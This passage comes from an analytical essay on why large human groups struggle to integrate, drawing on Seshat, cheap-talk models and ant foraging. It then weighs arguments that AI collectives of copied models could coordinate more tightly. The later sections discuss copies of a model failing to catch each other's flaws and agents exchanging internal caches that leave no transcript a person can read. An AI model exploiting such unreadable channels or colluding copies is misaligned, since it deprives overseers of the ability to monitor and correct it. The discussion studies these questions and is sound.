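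Imputation seems to be a smaller problem than one might expect, because each polity's scores varied little across the 20 versions of the dataset compared with the differences between polities. However, this check covers only the uncertainty that the coders recognized, and they assigned none to money. Scribes who wrote on bark or cloth may have left no surviving texts, and if coders conclude from this that a polity had no writing, all 20 versions will repeat the error.

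Seshat has had problems with missing data before. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, describe a 2019 *Nature* paper in which several of the databank's architects reported that complex societies came before belief in moralizing gods. That paper was retracted in 2021, after critics showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the researchers had recoded them as evidence of absence. Using only the observed data reversed the result. The threshold studies filled their gaps differently, so they don't share this error, but the episode shows how much a result can depend on the way coders treat missing data.

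The observations are not independent either. Iceland's Commonwealth counts three times, and neighbouring polities borrow scripts and coins from one another. The error bars on the threshold graph are calculated as if every observation in a window were separate evidence, which makes the averages look more certain than they are. An earlier Seshat analysis by Turchin, described in the same supplement, allowed for this by including shared language family and geographical spread. In that analysis, a polity's information systems depended most on what they had been one and two centuries before, then on language family, then on money and population. Population size therefore helped predict later information systems, but less than inherited culture did.

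The most consequential dispute over coding concerns the Inca. Cuzco is the only American region in the sample to cross the Information Threshold, with a complexity score of 0.02 in 1500, but its information balance was very low, at −2.26. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that a polity needs good information systems to cross the threshold. Cuzco crossed it because scale also raises the complexity score, so a polity can cross largely by being big. The archaeologist Steven Wernke argues that the coding is at fault because it rests on the assumption that signs stand for speech sounds, and so undervalues khipus. If he is right, the Inca fit the model better, but that again depends on what counts as writing.

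Shin and colleagues report a reviewer's related concern that a few unusual cases, such as large American societies without writing or small societies that had borrowed it, might have produced the whole pattern. They replied that the American cases weaken the pattern. This answers the concern about those cases but does little to address the small societies with borrowed scripts.

Both reviews that Nature Communications published with the paper were favourable. One reviewer asked whether the sequence would repeat, with industrial growth leading to another round of better information processing, or whether the cluster of high scores meant that the process ends. Shin and colleagues replied that it could not continue within Seshat's existing codes, whatever happened in reality. The reviewer also cautioned them against writing as if institutions wanted better records, when it is chiefs and other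 people who want them, often for their own benefit. This is a useful correction to the bottleneck argument, because a ruler may pay scribes to help him collect more tax from the people he already rules, with no thought of ruling more.

### War and farming as the causes of growth

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, used Seshat to test 17 possible causes of societies' growth and more than 100,000 combinations of them. In their best-supported model, more productive farming and new military technology together increased complexity, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC.

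According to *blossoms through time*, the Complexity Science Hub's visualization of the data, the measure of farming is the yield of the main starchy crop in tonnes per hectare per year. Military technology is an imperfect proxy for the intensity of conflict between societies, since a rich state can afford cavalry in peacetime and poor neighbours can fight constantly with clubs. Searching so many combinations also makes it more likely that one will fit well by chance. In *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (2023), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues again found that warfare and resources played a major role, but they used the same databank, so their support is only partly independent.

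War and farming could explain why rulers wanted more territory and how they fed an army, while records limited how much territory they could hold. These accounts conflict only if one is taken to be complete. If polities with good weapons and good harvests kept growing at the same rate with or without writing, an information bottleneck would not be needed to explain their growth. Evidence from the Americas does little to decide between the accounts, because Turchin and colleagues stress cavalry and Shin and colleagues stress transport, and both explanations point to the absence of horses.

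Turchin develops the argument about war in *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025). He argues that competition between societies pushed them to grow and to improve their institutions. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos list Feinman, the economist Oded Galor and the anthropologist Nikolay Kradin among those who disputed his conclusions in 2026. They say the critics generally objected to inferring causes from patterns across polities. The same objection applies to the thresholds.

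A newer analysis suggests there may be no thresholds. In the preprint *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies*, Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026) model institutional rules as a substitute for knowing people personally. They predict that complexity rises with the sixth root of population, and report that data on hundreds of polities support this. A polity with 64 times as many people would be about twice as complex, whether it grew from 1,000 or from 100,000. Kohler and colleagues had already allowed that information might limit growth more or less continually, since some of their specialists saw several smaller steps where the threshold model has two. A smooth curve fits a continual limit better, but it cannot show whether institutions or population grew first.

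### What would separate the two explanations

Kohler and colleagues suggest measuring growth rates. If a polity needs better information systems to keep growing, its expansion should slow before it adopts writing or money and speed up soon after. For example, its growth might fall from 30 per cent a century to 5 per cent, then return to 30 per cent once it had scribes. If growth instead provides the revenue for information systems, there should be no slow period, and scribes should appear after revenue has risen. Opie and Atkinson's finding that writing was more likely to emerge where taxation already existed fits the second sequence, though it concerns taxes rather than size.

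Even a clear slowdown followed by a recovery could have another cause. A ruler who conquers a literate neighbour gains scribes and land at once, and a new threat on the border can prompt both better armies and better records. The most informative cases would be polities that acquired writing for reasons unrelated to government, such as from missionaries or foreign merchants. If those near the Scale Threshold then outgrew similar neighbours with equally good land and weapons, a lack of records had probably been holding them back. If they used the script for prayers and stayed the same size, something else was limiting their growth.

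Large polities without durable records would test the stronger claim that information systems are necessary. Chaco is a weak counterexample because it was at its greatest extent only from about 1030 to 1140. A polity of several hundred thousand people that held together for centuries while relying on memory alone would be much stronger evidence against the claim.

Seshat's dates are too coarse for most of these comparisons. In Kansai, the script, the treasury and much of the territorial expansion all fall within about two centuries, so the databank has only two or three observations from which to determine their order. Dated inscriptions, tax documents and settlement surveys might date such changes to within a generation, but only in the few regions where enough of them survive. Inscriptions and tax documents also exist only where people had already begun to write.

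## Whether communication or conflict of interest sets the limit on integration

In the threshold model, growth is mainly a problem of handling information. But group members may also fail to act as one because they want different things. *A Survey of Agency Models of Organizations* (Levinthal, 1984) treats incomplete information and conflicting goals as separate features of organizations. Real groups nearly always have both, which makes it hard to tell how much harm each does.

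Two thought experiments separate the effects of communication and conflict of interest. In one, people can exchange unlimited information instantly but have partly opposed interests. In the other, they all want the same thing but can hardly communicate.

### Unlimited bandwidth with opposed interests

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what people with different interests can credibly tell one another. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and chooses a message to send. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk when messages are free to send and the receiver cannot check them.

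Suppose a village knows how much water its crops need, and an official decides how much to release. The need, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The official wants to release exactly θ, but the village wants θ + b, where b is its bias. If the official releases a, the official's loss is (a − θ)² and the village's is (a − θ − b)².

With no bias, the village reports its exact need and the official believes it. With a bias of 0.1, a village that needed 0.4 would report 0.5 if the official took reports at face value, and the official would soon learn to distrust the figures.

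A vaguer report can still be credible. Let the village say only whether its need is "low" or "high", with the line between them at a cut, c. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a game theory course at MIT, gives a general derivation, which in this case has three steps:

1. An official who hears "low" knows only that the need is between 0 and c, and releases the average, c/2. An official who hears "high" releases (1 + c)/2.
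2. A village whose need is exactly c wants c + b. It has to like both releases equally, or villages just to one side of the cut would change their report. So c + b must be halfway between the releases, which means that c + b = (1 + 2c)/4.
3. Solving for c gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

At a bias of 0.1, the cut between "low" and "high" is 0.3, and the official releases either 0.15 or 0.65. A village that needs 0.2 would like 0.3, but saying "high" would get it 0.65 and flood its fields, so it is better off truthfully saying "low" and getting 0.15.

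A third message is impossible at this bias. Each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4, by the same reasoning about villages at the cuts. Three intervals would take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole range is 1. At a bias of 0.25, even the single cut falls to 0, so the official learns nothing.

| Bias | Most messages the village can credibly use | Reduction in the official's average squared error |
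|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 100% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0% |

A wider channel does not change these figures. At a bias of 0.1, the village could send a thousand pages about its fields, and the official would still learn only whether its need was above 0.3. The village is also worse off, with an average loss of about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could commit to reporting its need exactly.

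The figures apply to a single message, and a longer conversation can do slightly better. In a scheme by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, which Wolitzky describes, the village first says whether its need is above 0.2. The two sides then hold a lottery, which gives a village that said yes a 5/9 chance to add whether its need is above 0.4. A village with a low need admits it at once, because otherwise it might lose the lottery and receive far too much water. The official's average squared error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and at this bias even a trusted mediator could not reduce it further. Longer conversations and mediators can also convey some information at some biases above 0.25.

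Conflict of interest is less of an obstacle when people have more than one thing to discuss. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who wants to sell either of two goods has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Most members of a real group agree about many things, so a model with a single disputed quantity probably understates how useful talk is.

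But the model also leaves out how to decide whose wishes count. Even if the official learned the exact need, the village would still want 0.1 more than the official wanted to give.

### Identical interests with almost no bandwidth

Ant colonies come close to the opposite case. A mature colony of red harvester ants has around 10,000 workers, about the number of people Hofmann and colleagues estimate lived in the largest Trypillia mega-site. No ant directs the others. In *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012) studied how these colonies adjust the number of ants out looking for seeds. Ants lose water while searching in the desert and regain it from the seeds they eat, so a colony that sends out too many foragers when food is scarce wastes water.

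A foraging ant almost always searches until it finds a seed and then goes straight home, so ants come back faster when seeds are plentiful. Just inside the nest, returning ants briefly touch antennae with ants waiting to leave. Frequent contacts prompt the waiting ants to go out. The number of foragers therefore follows the food supply, although no ant has an estimate of it.

Prabhakar and colleagues' model updates the rate of departure in short time slots:

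new rate = old rate − q × departures + c × returns − d

Each returning ant adds c to the rate at which ants leave. Each departure subtracts q, because fewer ants are then waiting at the entrance, and d makes the rate decay when there are few contacts. The rate cannot fall below a small minimum. The researchers set q at 0.05 and d at 0. If c is also 0.05, the rate is steady when as many ants leave as return, so if returns double, departures rise until they have doubled too.

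In 62 field trials, the researchers stopped returning foragers from entering the nest for about three minutes. Fewer ants left, and departures took time to recover after the foragers could return. The simulated departures were similar, but the researchers had fitted c separately to each trial. The match shows that such a simple rule can produce the behaviour, which is a weaker result than predicting it in advance.

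The task also suits a simple signal, because one ant can carry a seed alone and the colony only has to regulate how many ants go out. Species that gather food from richer patches often lay chemical trails, which other ants follow and strengthen. *Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency through a computationally inexpensive forager movement rule* describes this as stigmergy, communication through changes to the surroundings, which reduces how much each ant has to process. People do something similar when they leave a tablet in an archive for the next clerk.

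Relatedness helps explain why ants can rely on such signals. A male ant has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter. Full sisters therefore share all the genes they get from their father and, on average, half of those from their mother, which makes their relatedness 3/4. But harvester ant queens mate with several males, so many workers are half-sisters with a relatedness of 1/4.

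Ant workers' interests are close mainly because workers seldom reproduce and instead pass on their genes through the queen's offspring. But in many species workers can lay unfertilized eggs that develop into males, and their nestmates often destroy these eggs. So even colonies that have gone through a major evolutionary transition need some policing. A returning forager, however, has nothing to gain by misleading the others about food, and would struggle to do so without bringing back a seed.

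A group can perform poorly even when its members want the same thing. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2025), Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues had ants and people move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by narrow slits. Ants did better in larger groups, but people did not. When the researchers restricted communication, groups of people fell back on the most obvious moves and did worse. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, groups that could communicate did about as well as their average member.

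Ofer Feinerman, one of the researchers, told SciTechDaily that nestmates are sisters with common interests. Common interests cannot explain the whole contrast, because the people in each group also shared a goal. They had difficulty coordinating their ideas about how to reach it. Feinerman says in Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* that a single person still finds the puzzle easier than a large group of ants does. The ants gained more from working together, but they started from a much lower level.

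### Teams and the cost of honesty

Economists have a general theory of groups whose members want the same thing. Marschak published an early version in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) and developed it with Roy Radner in a 1972 book. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. *Roy Radner and incentive theory* (Maskin, 2001) explains that much of the theory is about how members should communicate when communication is costly. Levinthal reports that Marschak and Radner left out conflict partly to keep the mathematics manageable. They also assumed that organizations pay their members enough to secure their cooperation.

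A team can sometimes coordinate well with very few messages. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) models a central board that divides a scarce resource among enterprises that know more than the board does about their own production. The board announces a price, and each enterprise replies with the quantity it would want at that price. This single exchange works as well as if every enterprise had reported everything it knew.

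A simplified example shows why. A board has 14 tonnes of timber for two workshops. At a price of 5, one workshop asks for 5 tonnes and the other for 11, which is 2 tonnes too many. The board already knows that each workshop's demand falls by a tonne whenever the price rises by one. It therefore works out that they would want 4 and 10 tonnes at a price of 6, and gives them those amounts.

If the workshops care only about their own output, the same messages become unreliable. The smaller one could ask for 7 tonnes instead of 5. The board would then be 4 tonnes short and cut each request by 2, leaving the smaller workshop with 5 tonnes and the larger with 9. If we value timber at what each workshop would pay for it, the smaller one gains 5.5 and the larger one loses 6.5.

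Groves's solution is to let managers keep their own enterprise's profit and also pay each of them according to how well the board expects the other enterprises to do. The manager who exaggerated would gain 5.5 in timber but lose 6.5 in pay, and so would do better to be honest. The board needs no information beyond the messages it already receives.

In this case a payment scheme can remedy the conflict, and extra bandwidth would not help. But the scheme works only if the enterprises affect one another solely through the board's decisions and the board has the money and authority to run it. Even then, managers could profit by coordinating their lies. Few large societies meet these conditions for most of what their members disagree about.

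### Connecting people without integrating them

Large groups can also reduce how much their members need to communicate. In a 1962 article, the American social scientist Herbert Simon described systems as "nearly decomposable" when the parts within each unit affect one another much more than they affect other units. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms. Someone predicting a room's temperature next week needs to know the average temperature of the other rooms, but not the temperature of every cubicle.

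Dividing a group into such units reduces the number of pairs in the same way as nested consensus, but Simon's idea also requires that a summary of each unit be enough for the others. When a dispute between two members of different units matters to everyone, the summaries leave out something important.

Units that need little from one another are also less integrated. Groves contrasts his enterprises, which are linked only through the board, with a "fully integrated organization". Early Ghana was roughly a loosely linked system like Groves's enterprises, since its king left subject groups to run most of their own affairs. Weak links can still have large effects over longer periods, just as the rooms in Simon's building eventually reach the same temperature.

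Prices connect people more closely. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge that no one person has. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers thousands of kilometres away use less of it without knowing about the mine. Prices also reduce the incentive to exaggerate, because anyone who claims to need more tin has to pay for it.

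People who trade this way can become highly dependent on one another, which is one part of integration. But they do not make a joint decision about tin, and prices do little to settle where to dig a shared canal or whether to go to war. If each farmer had to pay according to how much the canal was worth to them, many would claim it was worth little. The economists Farrell and Rabin suspect that most information sharing does not happen through prices. Markets also need a way to stop theft and enforce debts, which prices alone do not provide.

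### How much bandwidth can explain

Defenders of the information account can reasonably reply that conflict of interest does so much damage because monitoring people and enforcing agreements also take bandwidth. Levinthal writes that with complete information, explicit contracts could overcome conflicting goals. Maskin similarly points out that a superior who can observe people's actions perfectly can simply order the right ones.

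Maskin gives the example of a worker whose effort the employer cannot see. Output is equally likely to be 2 or 0 if the worker tries, and always 0 if the worker shirks, so an output of 0 could mean bad luck or no effort. Effort costs the worker 1/8, so the worker will try only if pay is at least 1/4 higher when output is 2. A hard-working but unlucky worker then earns less than a lucky one. An employer who could watch the work could pay a fixed wage instead.

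Group size makes the problem worse. If four people share their output equally, someone who produces 100 fewer units loses 25. In a group of 1,000, the same person loses 0.1 and has much less reason to work. According to *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that measuring each person's contribution may cost too much when people produce something together. Members of a large group may also meet the same partners less often. This matters because Radner showed that when an employer and worker are patient and deal with each other repeatedly, they can do nearly as well as if the employer could see the worker's effort.

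More bandwidth can also let people send evidence instead of cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Lu-Šara's sealed receipts roughly fit the second kind of model, since he could lose a receipt but could not easily invent one. If the water official could send inspectors to every field, the village's bias would no longer stop the official from getting the necessary information.

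This reply works for much of the conflict over hidden work and false reports. It works less well where nobody can check what someone knows, such as how much a family values a burial ground in the path of a canal. A faster channel would carry the family's claim sooner but would not make it easier to verify.

Perfect information also does not give people a reason to keep their promises. If two villages agree to clear half a canal each and one stops digging, both may see it at once, but someone still has to be willing and able to make that village continue. Levinthal's statement assumes that contracts are enforceable, but an enforcer strong enough to hold the villages to their agreement may also be strong enough to take their harvest. The villages must also agree on how to share the benefits before they have a contract to enforce.

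The !Kung camps suggest that people who know a great deal about one another can still have a lot of conflict. Camp members lived close together but still accused one another of stinginess and of sharing meat improperly. Some of these quarrels may have come from mistakes about who had received what, but people who knew exactly how much meat each family had could still disagree about how much each family deserved.

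Limited human bandwidth therefore explains well why the members of a large group cannot all take part in every decision, and it explains much of the effort that supervision takes. It explains less about why well-informed people fail to reach agreements or break the ones they have made. The relative importance of bandwidth and conflict of interest probably varies from one decision to another, and no study in this literature measures it for whole societies.

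Recent history offers rough evidence that limited bandwidth was not the main thing keeping people from deciding together. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 by 2011, while long-distance communication became far cheaper. Trade between countries also grew enormously, so people came to depend more on strangers abroad even as they divided into more independent states. However, much of the increase in membership came from the end of colonial empires that had held people together partly by force, and many other things changed as well.

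## The argument that AI collectives could integrate more tightly than any human society

If limited bandwidth explains only part of why large human groups fail to act as one, faster communication alone would not make a group of AI agents much more unified. Most writers who expect very large and unified AI collectives don't rely on speed alone. They also point out that anyone can copy software, and that copies of one worker might all want the same thing. Their arguments can be combined into one, though none of them states it in exactly this form:

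1. The cost of communicating with people and monitoring them limits how tightly a large human group can integrate.
2. AI agents avoid most of that cost.
3. Copies of one model also share goals.
4. No other obstacle of similar size takes the place of these costs.
5. AI collectives could therefore integrate more tightly than any human society.

### From emulated brains to automated firms

The earliest detailed version of this argument concerns emulations, programs that would imitate particular human brains closely enough to do the same jobs. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

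Superorganisms made up of emulations would be more productive than emulations that cared about their own survival. An employer could save a worker's state when it was most alert, run a fresh copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Employers could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best pupils. Self-concerned emulations would try to escape deletion, but members of a superorganism would accept it. If competition drove wages down to the cost of computing, even a modest advantage in productivity could price self-concerned emulations out of the market.

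Superorganisms would also have stable goals. Each copy starts with the loyalties of the original, which an employer can test in advance, and deleting the copy after a short time gives its values little chance to change. A government could staff its whole bureaucracy and police force with such copies. Shulman thought these staff could protect a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian state permanent.

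The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to digital minds in general in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, he expected digital minds to have well-aligned goals because they could be duplicates, and, at least in some designs, to share memories. A commenter on a 2019 post by Wei Dai quotes a passage saying that human organizations lose efficiency as they grow, partly because their members have their own preferences, which the parts of an AI system need not have.

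In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) applied this to companies. He argued that companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. He then imagined a company staffed entirely by artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. If these AGIs shared the chief executive's aims, the company would avoid the costs of differing values, including monitoring, office politics and withheld information. Considering efficiency alone, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy. He later noted that many intellectuals had once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about predicting the future from theory.

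In *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives communication a larger role. He writes that the head of Google cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but that copies of an AI chief executive could review every change to the code, answer every customer and pass what they learned to a central copy. He is only 25 per cent sure that this is roughly how such firms would work. He also doubts that one firm would take over the whole economy, because internal plans can drift from reality unless profits and losses correct them.

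Dai argues that conflicting values are the main thing holding human groups back, while Patel also blames how little one manager can take in. Dai's version is harder to dismiss, because people can have conflicts of interest even when they communicate well. But it depends almost entirely on whether copies of an AI share goals.

### Hanson's reply to Shulman

The economist Robin Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Hanson, 2011). He began with the history of species and human organizations, in which successful systems often enforce shared values at small scales but much less at larger ones. For example, a brain is more unified than a family, and a firm is more unified than a nation.

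Hanson also questioned whether values would be easy to share. In his reading, Shulman treats a mind's values as something like a small file that takes almost no resources to copy. Hanson doubted that anyone can easily separate values from the rest of a large mind. As parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources.

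The benefits of more sharing might also be smaller than they look, since "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". If they outweighed the drawbacks, that would justify somewhat larger groups than exist today, not a single worldwide group.

Hanson also objected that constantly replacing emulated workers with copies of one saved state would reduce innovation, because copies that adapt to different tasks learn different things and may be hard to merge. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. He also argued that evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so making them still more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

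He thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay to keep running. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of others, and applying the same rules among copies of one emulation would add little cost.

Hanson conceded only that, because training is expensive, all the workers in some range of jobs would probably be copies of one intensely trained emulation and could coordinate a bit better as a result. He saw no reason to expect this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

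The historical pattern is a weaker objection than it seems, because nobody has ever staffed a nation with copies of one loyal person. The difficulty of merging what copies learn is a more serious objection. Dai thinks it applies less to AGIs than to emulations, because the best emulations for different jobs would come from different people with different values, while copies of an AGI could specialize and "probably" keep the same values. That is plausible, but he gives no evidence for it.

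Dai also asked Hanson which other factors make coordination hard, and reported getting no answer. One answer is that members may have different ideas about how to reach a shared goal, as the people moving the T-shaped load did. The AI researcher Rohin Shah told Dai something similar about large companies, where he had found it hard to understand a huge, complicated plan but had not disagreed with it. Dai replied that a company could run its divisions almost as separate firms, with a chief executive who looks for rare chances to coordinate them. That would reduce communication by making the company less integrated.

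### Copying a worker, its weights and its memory

A developer can train a language model once and run many copies of it, whereas each new surgeon needs years of training. If an extra $10 million of training makes a model an expert in some field, the cost is $1,000 per copy for 10,000 copies. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* argues that this can produce increasing returns. With twice the computing power, a company could run twice as many copies and also train a more efficient model, so output would more than double if prices stayed the same. Greater output does not require tighter integration, though, since 10,000 copies could produce a great deal without ever making a joint decision.

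Shared weights contribute more directly to integration. Copies of a model that receive exactly the same text assign the same probabilities to every possible next word, so one copy can estimate how another will understand an instruction by reading it. Developers also need to do less testing, because the result of thoroughly testing a model in one state applies to every copy in that state.

Identical weights do not guarantee shared goals, however. If a selfish worker were copied a thousand times, each copy would rather see another deleted than be deleted itself. For this reason, Shulman specified members who were willing to sacrifice themselves. Agents would also have conflicting goals if each were instructed to secure as much computing time as possible for its own project. They would then have reasons to exaggerate, so Crawford and Sobel's limits on credible messages would apply to them too.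 Copying produces a common aim only when the original's aim concerns an outcome, such as finishing a bridge, rather than the copy's own position.

The simplest shared memory is a set of files that all the agents can read and edit. It resembles the archive at Umma more than a single mind, because each agent still has to find the right file and read it. A developer could instead retrain the model on what all the copies had learned, so that new copies would know it without reading the files. Patel expects AI firms to merge knowledge partly in this way. If he is right, much of Hanson's objection about merging would no longer apply, but the retraining would have to add each specialist's skills without damaging the others'.

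### Human speech and machine links

Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Speakers of some languages convey less with each syllable but say more syllables per second, so the rates are similar. Zheng and Meister later put the rate of human behaviour in general, such as typing or playing a game, at about 10 bits per second. The figure for speech is higher partly because Coupé and colleagues judged how predictable each syllable was from only the one before it. A listener who follows the whole sentence can predict more, and so learns less from each syllable.

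The figures for models in the table are illustrative. Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The figures are based on an assumed four characters per token and about one bit of new information per character, a common estimate for English.

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Human behaviour, such as typing | about 10 |
| Person reading 250 words a minute | about 25 |
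| Human speech | about 39 |
| Model writing 100 tokens a second | about 400 |
| Model reading 10,000 tokens a second | about 40,000 |
| Network link of 100 gigabits a second | 100,000,000,000 |

The link carries about 2.6 billion times as many bits as speech, but that ratio greatly overstates the advantage of AI agents. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second conveys only about ten times as much as a speaker, and a faster link would not make it write faster. Similarly, Bostrom noted that digital components can communicate about two million times faster than neurons, but this describes how fast signals travel, not how quickly a mind can understand them.

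Reading speed matters more for integration than writing speed, because as a group grows, each member has more messages to read but no more to write. In the table, the model reads about 1,600 times as fast as the person, which would let far more members follow one discussion, provided each could also use what it had read.

### Exchanging internal states instead of text

Agents might communicate better if they didn't have to put everything into words. As a model reads, it computes lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token and stores them in a key-value (KV) cache, which it uses to write each new token. A sender can pass its cache to a receiver, which then continues roughly as if it had read the sender's text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, covers 18 methods of exchanging caches and other internal states. Patel expects such exchanges to bring "approximately no miscommunication,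 ever again".

A cache is much larger than the text it represents. For the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1,000 tokens of text take up about four kilobytes, while their cache takes up about 29 megabytes at the usual precision, roughly 7,000 times as much. But a copy of the same model could rebuild this cache by reading the text, so sending the cache saves the receiver work without adding any information about the text. A cache can contain more information than a message when it also covers material that the sender read and left out of the message, though the sender could have forwarded that material as text.

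The most informative test, in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026), shows that caches can carry facts between copies of a model. It used LatentMAS, a system in which the copies pass caches along a chain. In one experiment, the sender read four invented facts that paired made-up words, and the receiver answered a multiple-choice question about them. With the sender's cache, the receiver got all 500 questions right in each of three runs. When the sender had read irrelevant facts instead, the receiver scored 23 to 25 per cent, about as well as guessing among four options.

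They next used standard tests in mathematics and science, which the receiver could attempt alone, and sometimes gave it a cache from a different question. Across three sizes of one model, this changed scores by less than 2.8 percentage points, the average improvement over text reported for LatentMAS. On a medical test, blanking out the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping in the wrong question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Most of the benefit therefore came from receiving some well-formed cache, not from what the sender had worked out about the question, so better scores on such tests are poor evidence that the agents are sharing thoughts.

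The receiver again answered all 500 questions correctly when Cheng and colleagues put the invented facts directly into its prompt as plain text. With another model, Mistral-Nemo, text led to at least 499 correct answers and caches to only 420 to 431. They included the text version as a check rather than a fair comparison, because it also changed the prompt. Still, these results give no sign that caches convey facts more reliably than text.

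Sharing caches is much harder between different models than between copies of the same one. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave a receiving agent a passage with the answer removed and let it consult the cache of an agent that had read the full version. When both agents were copies of one small model, a small trained adapter let the receiver do as well as if it had read the full passage itself. When they came from different model families, the receiver did only about as well as one with no help, in every arrangement the researchers tried. They also say that agents in every deployed system of this kind still exchange text.

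A translator trained for one particular pair of models can work better. In early experiments in *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026), one such translator was 8.5 times faster than communication by text and improved accuracy. But each pair of models needs its own translator, or two if information has to flow both ways. Connecting every pair among 20 different models in both directions takes 380 translators, so the engineering work again grows with the number of pairs. Copies of one model avoid this work, and agents that communicate by text need no translators.

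### The cost of reading everything

If 1,000 agents each write 1,000 tokens in a round, and every agent reads what all the others wrote, each agent reads 999,000 tokens and the group reads about a billion in total. With 10,000 agents, the total would be about 100 billion.

At 10,000 tokens a second, each of the 1,000 agents needs about 100 seconds to read one round. But one round nearly fills a million-token context window, so the agents would have to discard or summarize most of it before the second round. In such a discussion, the context window becomes a limit well before network speed does.

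Copies can avoid some of this work. If they all need the same messages in the same order, one copy can read the million tokens and give its cache to the rest, which reduces the reading a thousandfold. But each agent would still have to look up all the stored tokens for every token it wrote, so a thousand agents writing 1,000 tokens each would make about a trillion look-ups in every layer of the model.

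Another solution would be an editor, an agent that reads all the messages and writes a 1,000-token digest for the others. The total would then fall from a billion token-reads to about two million. The digest would be only a thousandth as long as the messages, so the editor would decide what the other agents learned. A chain of command reduces communication in a similar way and carries the same risk of control loss. Researchers would have to test whether working teams of agents need an editor.

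### How copies drift apart and make the same mistakes

A model's output depends on its context as well as its weights. Copies that start out identical will behave differently after one handles customer complaints for a month and another handles contracts. They may then reach different conclusions about whether a product is ready, even if they share the goal of helping the company succeed.

A company could prevent this by resetting its agents often, as Shulman proposed for emulations, but each reset erases what the agent has learned. If an agent needs two hours to understand a project and is reset after eight, it spends a quarter of its time catching up. The company could instead reset the agent to a state saved after the first two hours, but then copies on different projects would already differ after each reset.

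Giving every agent all the information doesn't solve the problem either. If 1,000 agents each read a different million tokens a day, the group takes in a billion, and an agent with a million-token window can hold only a thousandth of that. Each agent will not know most of what the group knows, as in human societies. Making the agents' contexts more alike also reduces what the group gains from having many agents.

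Shared weights also lead to shared errors. If 101 agents each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Real copies of a model fall in between, because models usually choose their words partly at random and copies may have read different things.

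This weakens supervision as well. The receipts at Umma worked partly because the people involved in a transfer had opposite interests in what the scribe recorded. A copy that checks another copy's work may miss the same flaw the other missed, and if training gave the model a bad aim, the checker will have that aim too. But shared errors do not make a group less integrated, and they may even help it act as one, since its members will seldom disagree about a mistake they all make.

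### Copies under one owner and agents with different owners

A buyer and a seller can each use a copy of the same model to negotiate for them. The two agents have identical weights, but one has instructions to get a low price and the other a high one. They can exchange offers much faster than people can, but the speed does not bring their clients' interests any closer.

Each agent also has to decide whether to believe what the other sends, and internal states are no more trustworthy than text. When Cheng and colleagues gave a receiver the cache from the wrong set of invented facts, about 64 per cent of its answers matched the wrong set, compared with 21 to 23 per cent when the cache held only irrelevant facts. A dishonest sender might exploit this, and the exchange leaves no transcript that a person can read. *KVMARK* (2026) treats checking that nobody altered a cache in transit as a separate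 problem, which earlier work on exchanging caches did not address.

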